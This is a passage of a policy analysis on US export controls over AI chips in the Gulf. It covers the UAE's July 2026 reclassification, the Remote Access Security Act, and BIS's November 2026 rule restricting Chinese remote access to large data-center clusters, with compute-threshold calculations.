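In October 2024, a group of American researchers travelled to the UAE, where they interviewed officials and toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. Lennart Heim, who had helped develop the idea of know-your-customer (KYC) checks for computing, co-wrote the resulting CSIS paper with three others.

Representatives of G42 and Microsoft said that security matched normal US commercial standards. G42 shared documents listing more than 100 controls it had adopted from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, along with licence requirements such as keeping records and reporting violations to BIS. The documents also described enhanced checks on customers, especially those who trained frontier models. A G42 executive complained that compliance had raised the company's costs so much that it was losing customers to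 less strict competitors.

The researchers found nothing that contradicted these accounts, but wrote that they could not fully verify them. The UAE government paid for some participants' travel and accommodation, though RAND paid for its own staff. CSIS reports that the UAE had no input into the paper.

Visitors on a tour like this can inspect the locks and cameras, ask what equipment is in the racks and, with enough time, count it. They would not notice any trace of remote customers. To find out whether a Chinese firm was among those customers, the researchers would have needed the customer list, ownership records and usage logs, probably for several months. The complaint about costs is some evidence that G42 was taking compliance seriously, but it came from a company that was asking for more chips and lighter rules.

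### The UAE rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, the list of favoured partners. The change did not open the country to every buyer. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced chips can go there without a licence only if the final recipient and all end users are on an approved list. At the time of the rule, the list contained:

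- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors;
- G42 and Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The old licence requirement remains for everyone else, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*. G42 and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and if they have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it.

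The approved companies no longer need the licences through which BIS had set its conditions, and the published approvals contain no new limit on remote customers. Under section 750.7 of the EAR, licence conditions generally end once the same item could be shipped without a licence, so the conditions on chips already delivered probably lapsed as well.

The requirement that all end users be approved did not necessarily keep Chinese customers out. The EAR define an end user as someone who receives and ultimately uses an item, and BIS had held since 2009 that a cloud customer does not receive the hardware. On that reading, G42 is the end user of its chips, regardless of who logs in to use them.

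Some restrictions survived. BIS noted that approval does not override the EAR's controls on particular end uses and end users, so a company still needed a licence if, for example, it knew that the chips would support weapons of mass destruction. Microsoft's contract with G42 and the promises of May 2025 do not depend on a licence requirement, so they could still keep Chinese firms out, but breaching them would not necessarily violate US export law.

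### The dispute over the rule

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the change removed the limits on China's remote access to data centers in the UAE, because the US had imposed them through licences that no longer applied. It also argues that Washington now had less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, and that the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments in return.

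BIS justified the rule by the UAE's record as a partner, citing the country's designation as a Major Defense Partner in 2024, its support during the war with Iran, its investments in the US and its own system of trade controls. BIS also noted that it keeps an export control officer in the UAE. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, adds that the rule created revenue opportunities for US companies.

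Emirati officials had argued for a change well before the rule. In 2024 they told the CSIS group that it was unfair to put the UAE in the same category as countries such as Yemen when it had cooperated with the US on space and nuclear power. They also wanted a clear path to a better classification. Microsoft executives argued for a change on commercial grounds, saying that the UAE would find it hard to switch to Huawei if it built its systems on American cloud services.

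Neither BIS's reasons nor the Emirati ones answer the objection about remote access. An export control officer can ask where chips are, but has little to enforce if renting them to a Chinese company is lawful. Just Security's account of the legal change therefore seems right for the approved companies. But its description of G42's access to US technology as "near-unfettered" goes too far. G42's approval lasts only nine months, so if G42 hopes to renew it, the company has a strong reason not to be caught serving Tencent.

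BIS did not explain why it left Saudi Arabia under licensing. Its stated reasons for favouring the UAE are specific to that country, and Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned. Just Security suggests that the administration also wanted to reward the UAE for its vocal support in the war, and notes that Sheikh Tahnoun had bought a stake of about $500 million in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy. It expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment. For now, Humain still needs a licence for each new supply of advanced chips, and BIS can attach conditions about Humain's customers.

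### How much is running

Whatever the rules allow, customers can rent only chips that are installed and running. There is no public total for the Gulf, and the available figures mix installed chips with chips that companies may buy. The conversions below are rough and use peak speeds for 16-bit calculations.

| Company | Chips | Approximate H100-equivalents | What is known about delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
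| Microsoft, UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | 7,000 | In the country by November 2025 |
| Microsoft, UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | 19,000 | Licensed in September 2025 |
| G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 86,000 | Only a "first batch" before July 2026 |
| Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 86,000 | At least some in December 2025 |

If all these chips were running, they would provide about 200,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the 1 million that the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to be renting worldwide at the end of 2026. The actual figure could be well below 200,000, though G42 and Microsoft may have received more chips since July. Other operators add to the total. Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company, has deployed 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026), but some of them may be outside the Gulf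 because its expansion includes a data center in the US.

The war has taken other capacity out of use. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again in July, and its cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that included a map of its supposed location, near an air base that hosts US troops.

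Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans for the 5 GW campus. Most of it would probably become a network of data centers around the country, some underground and with air defences. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The first phase is to stay where it is, with added protection. Satellite images suggest that construction has continued through the fighting.

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, due in 2026, could hold around 100,000 chips, more than all the GB300s the US approved for G42 and Humain in 2025. On 17 November, a press release carried in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) still described that capacity as "supposed to be live this year".

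## The extension of controls to remote access in 2026, and its effect on a Gulf campus

Congress had been working on a bill to control remote access for more than two years when BIS issued its own rule in November 2026. The bill would give BIS power over the remote rental of chips, while the rule relies on BIS's existing power over the chips themselves. The rule applies to the Gulf's largest data centers, even though Washington relaxed its controls on the UAE four months earlier.

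### The Remote Access Security Act

The EAR rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the president to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power did not count as any of these. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access as a fourth activity that BIS could license and penalise.

The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than where the item is. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill would not itself ban any rentals, because BIS would still have to write regulations saying which items and customers need a licence, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access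 Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS could enforce those regulations against companies outside the US, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. That would matter in the Gulf because data centers in the Middle East and Southeast Asia could generally sell such access to Chinese companies as of July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026).

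The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 51 votes to 0, and the full House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026.

The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is narrower. It covers only customers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only items on the Commerce Control List, which names the goods and technologies under specific controls. The Secretary would have to find that a use "has demonstrated" a serious risk, which is harder to show than that it could pose one. The power would expire after ten years.

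The Senate bill also covers only infrastructure as a service. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, criticises this limit because a Chinese company could train the same model on the same chips through a managed platform, where the provider supplies the training software, and BIS would have no power to stop it. IAPS wants the Senate to add such platforms. The House definition seems broad enough to cover finished software too, which could let BIS control foreign access to American AI models. IAPS thinks Congress should set careful limits on that power if it wants BIS to have it.

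Neither definition clearly covers a customer who travels to the chips. The engineers who took hard drives to Malaysia in 2025 were in the same country as the chips they planned to use. If they had worked inside the data center, their access would arguably not have been remote.

Industry objects mostly to cost and uncertainty. Latham & Watkins warns that the bill could substantially increase compliance work for companies that use or provide cloud services. The American Action Forum, a think tank, was concerned that attempts to close loopholes in the chip controls could unintentionally stifle AI innovation. The large cloud companies do not appear to have opposed the bill publicly.

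The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and there is no sign that the Senate had voted on it by early December 2026. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report of 16 November, mentions only its passage in the House. Freshfields suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. Otherwise it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

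A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). US law generally prohibits providers from disclosing customers' content or records, so a company that reports a suspicious Chinese customer takes a legal risk. Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, announced the bill on 26 June 2026, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) gives its introduction date as 30 June. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) quotes Moolenaar as saying the bill would "require" companies to verify their users' identity, but the sponsors' description of the bill contains no such duty. The bill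 could help Microsoft or Oracle report a customer in Abu Dhabi. It would probably make less difference to G42 or Humain, which are bound mainly by local law and their own contracts.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. BIS issued the 132-page rule without prior public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

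The central provision is an end-use control, which means the licence requirement depends on how the chips will be used. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center, in any location, that will give a Chinese company access to a significant volume of computing power. The rule treats companies from Macau and the other D:5 countries the same way.

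A supplier cannot avoid "knowledge" by ignoring warning signs. The rule also requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A company selling servers to Humain would therefore have to ask who owns Humain and who its customers are.

The rule applies the 2023 ownership test to the data center's customers. It also covers indirect access, so it would still apply if a Singapore reseller rented a large cluster in Abu Dhabi for Alibaba.

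A volume counts as significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Morrison Foerster explains that this can be the total at one data center or across "linked" data centers, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting a large cluster between two buildings and running them as one.

The control also applies when the use of a chip changes after delivery. If G42 installs chips for Emirati hospitals and later gives Tencent remote access to a large block of them, G42 needs a licence, even if the original sale did not require one. BIS applied a similar idea in its May 2025 guidance, but only to training that might support weapons or military intelligence. The new rule has no such limit, and it covers running models as well as training them.

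Commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption could be valuable to Alibaba and ByteDance, which run very large recommender systems and also develop advanced AI models. An operator might find it hard to tell whether a customer was using its chips only for the exempt purpose, since the same chips can also do work that isn't exempt.

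BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that a Chinese company's subsidiary faces when it buys chips in the Gulf. BIS could therefore approve a large Chinese rental if it considered the safeguards adequate.

Data centers that already provided more than the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

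### Whether the bill is still needed

The rule requires a licence for moving chips or changing their use, and it treats the data center's customers as part of that use. It still does not require a licence for a cloud service as such. This fits the 2018 Act, which gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers but does not mention remote access. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that BIS has materially narrowed the 2009 position but has not entirely overturned it.

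The method works well when an operator needs new chips or takes on a new Chinese customer. It is less convincing when a data center continues an existing rental, since nobody ships a chip or changes its use. This may be why BIS threatens existing providers with future export restrictions. The rule also does not seem to cover a Chinese company renting chips inside the United States, because an "in-country transfer" takes place within a foreign country. The House bill could cover both cases.

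Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of past deployments "significant but contestable". Any claim that ordinary commercial rentals already needed a licence would be hard to reconcile with the 2009 opinion, and Wiley believes US export controls did not bar such rentals before November. Whether past rentals needed a licence matters to operators that could face penalties for old contracts and to those deciding whether to apply within the 90 days.

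The bill's supporters have also given opponents of the rule an argument. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) said in June that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreign companies trained models on controlled chips remotely. BIS can answer that it is licensing the chips, over which its authority is clear. The 2018 Act also exempts most export rules from ordinary court review, so a challenge would be difficult. BIS probably does not need the bill to stop a new large rental in the Gulf, but the bill would strengthen the legal basis for controls on existing rentals.

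### How much computing the threshold allows

The number of chips the threshold allows varies widely by chip model. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds, excluding the higher figures Nvidia gives for calculations that skip zeros, and the bit length that produces the highest TPP.

| Chip | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | TPP | Most chips within the threshold | Share of a 35,000-chip site |
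|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 at 16 bits | 15,832 | 757 | 2.2% |
| B200 | 2,250 at 16 bits | 36,000 | 333 | 1.0% |
| GB300 | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 | 0.6% |

The GB300 is the relevant chip for the Gulf, because in 2025 the US approved up to 35,000 of them for each of G42 and Humain. A Chinese customer could remotely use about one in every 175 of either company's approved chips before the rule applied. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia is 108 times the size of the largest B200 cluster within the rule's threshold.

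BIS has not yet made clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of a site's Chinese customers together. Wiley describes it as computing power provided "to an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and to the total at a data center. BIS itself uses both the singular and the plural. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rented 150 GB300s at the same site, each would be below the limit, but their combined 450 chips would be more than twice the limit. A cautious operator would add them up until BIS clarifies the point. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies address the threshold and the method of aggregation in their comments.

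To see what a customer could train just below the threshold, take 757 H100s running for 60 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed:

757 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 5.18 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 operations

For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), using about 37 billion parameters for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about twice what the smaller cluster could do in two months. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At that rate, 757 H100s would need about five months.

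DeepSeek-V3 was one of the best openly available models of its time, but it is now two years old, and better training methods would get more from the same computing power. Because TPP measures speed rather than total use, a customer could also run the same cluster for a year, performing about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, without passing the threshold. That is nearly three times DeepSeek-V3's total, though less than a tenth of the 10^26 operations at which President Biden's 2023 order would have required a report. The threshold therefore prevents a Chinese company from quickly training a very large model at one site without a licence, but allows it to train smaller models, run experiments, fine-tune an existing model and serve one to customers.

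### A campus in Abu Dhabi and one in Saudi Arabia

G42 can receive chips without a licence under the UAE rule of July 2026, but this probably doesn't exempt it from the November control. BIS said in July that its approvals did not override end-use controls, and the November control applies to data centers "wherever located". BIS's summary of the control lists only one exemption, for recommender systems. No known licence exception for A:5 countries would allow G42 or Oracle to serve a large Chinese customer from Abu Dhabi.

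Serving such a customer could also put a data center's licence-free supply of chips at risk. On its face, the rule requires a licence for chips going to a data center that serves Chinese companies above the threshold, including chips those companies will never use. If G42 gave Tencent access to 1,000 GB300s in a 35,000-chip data center, about 3% of the total, its suppliers might need a licence for every later shipment of advanced chips to that site.

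The UAE reportedly plans to spread most of the 5 GW campus around the country, but the sites' Chinese customers would still be counted together if the sites balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Cloud companies often link data centers so that a service can continue when one fails. Depending on how broadly BIS reads "linked", Microsoft might therefore have to count Chinese customers of its data centers well beyond the UAE.

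The November rule restores much of the control that Just Security thought Washington had given up in July, but only for large rentals. If G42 rented 100 GB300s to a Chinese company and had no other Chinese customers, the rule would not require a licence, though G42's promises to Microsoft might prohibit the deal.

In Saudi Arabia, BIS can still ban even a small Chinese rental through the conditions on Humain's chip licences. Regardless of those unpublished conditions, the November rule also requires Humain to get a licence for the change of use if it later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold to chips already in the country.

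### Possible ways around the rule

A Chinese company could rent 200 GB300s at each of ten unlinked sites and have 2,000 in total. Training one large model this way would be inconvenient, because the chips have to exchange results frequently and connections between distant sites are slow. But researchers have developed training methods that need less communication, and a company that wants to serve users or run separate experiments doesn't need to connect the sites. BIS could count a customer's rentals across all operators, but it would need information that no single operator has.

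Hidden ownership is a more familiar problem. The rule covers indirect access and requires operators to look for Chinese control behind a foreign company, so a Chinese firm cannot legally avoid it by using a shell company in Singapore. But finding out who is behind a shell company is hard, as the Megaspeed case showed. The knowledge test makes it easier to punish an operator that ignores obvious signs, but it doesn't help operators detect a customer that hides its ownership carefully.

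Enforcement would be difficult if a Gulf government supported the operator, because US officials can't simply enter a data center in Riyadh and seize its customer records. BIS has therefore threatened consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, a downgrade in export status and Entity List designations for the companies involved. These threats are credible in the Gulf for now because the UAE could lose its place in A:5, G42's approval expires in April 2027, and both G42 and Humain want many more chips than they have. The threats would become somewhat less effective once a campus had most of the hardware it needed, though operators would still want to replace older chips.

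### Reactions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will have to settle the ambiguities in the rule even though it says others wrote it.

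The announcement followed a public dispute over Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The dispute leaves some doubt about how strictly the administration will apply its case-by-case review.

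Nvidia, the large cloud companies and the Gulf governments do not appear to have commented publicly on what the rule means for the Gulf. The clearest commercial response from the region came from Damac, which dropped its Malaysian project the day after the rule took effect. However, the rule also introduced a separate licence requirement for advanced chips in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips going to companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, subject to reporting. Damac, a Dubai company, may have been reacting to that requirement, so its decision is weak evidence of how Gulf operators will treat Chinese companies in the Gulf.

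China's Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November by warning of countermeasures if the US acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The rule had appeared on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year.
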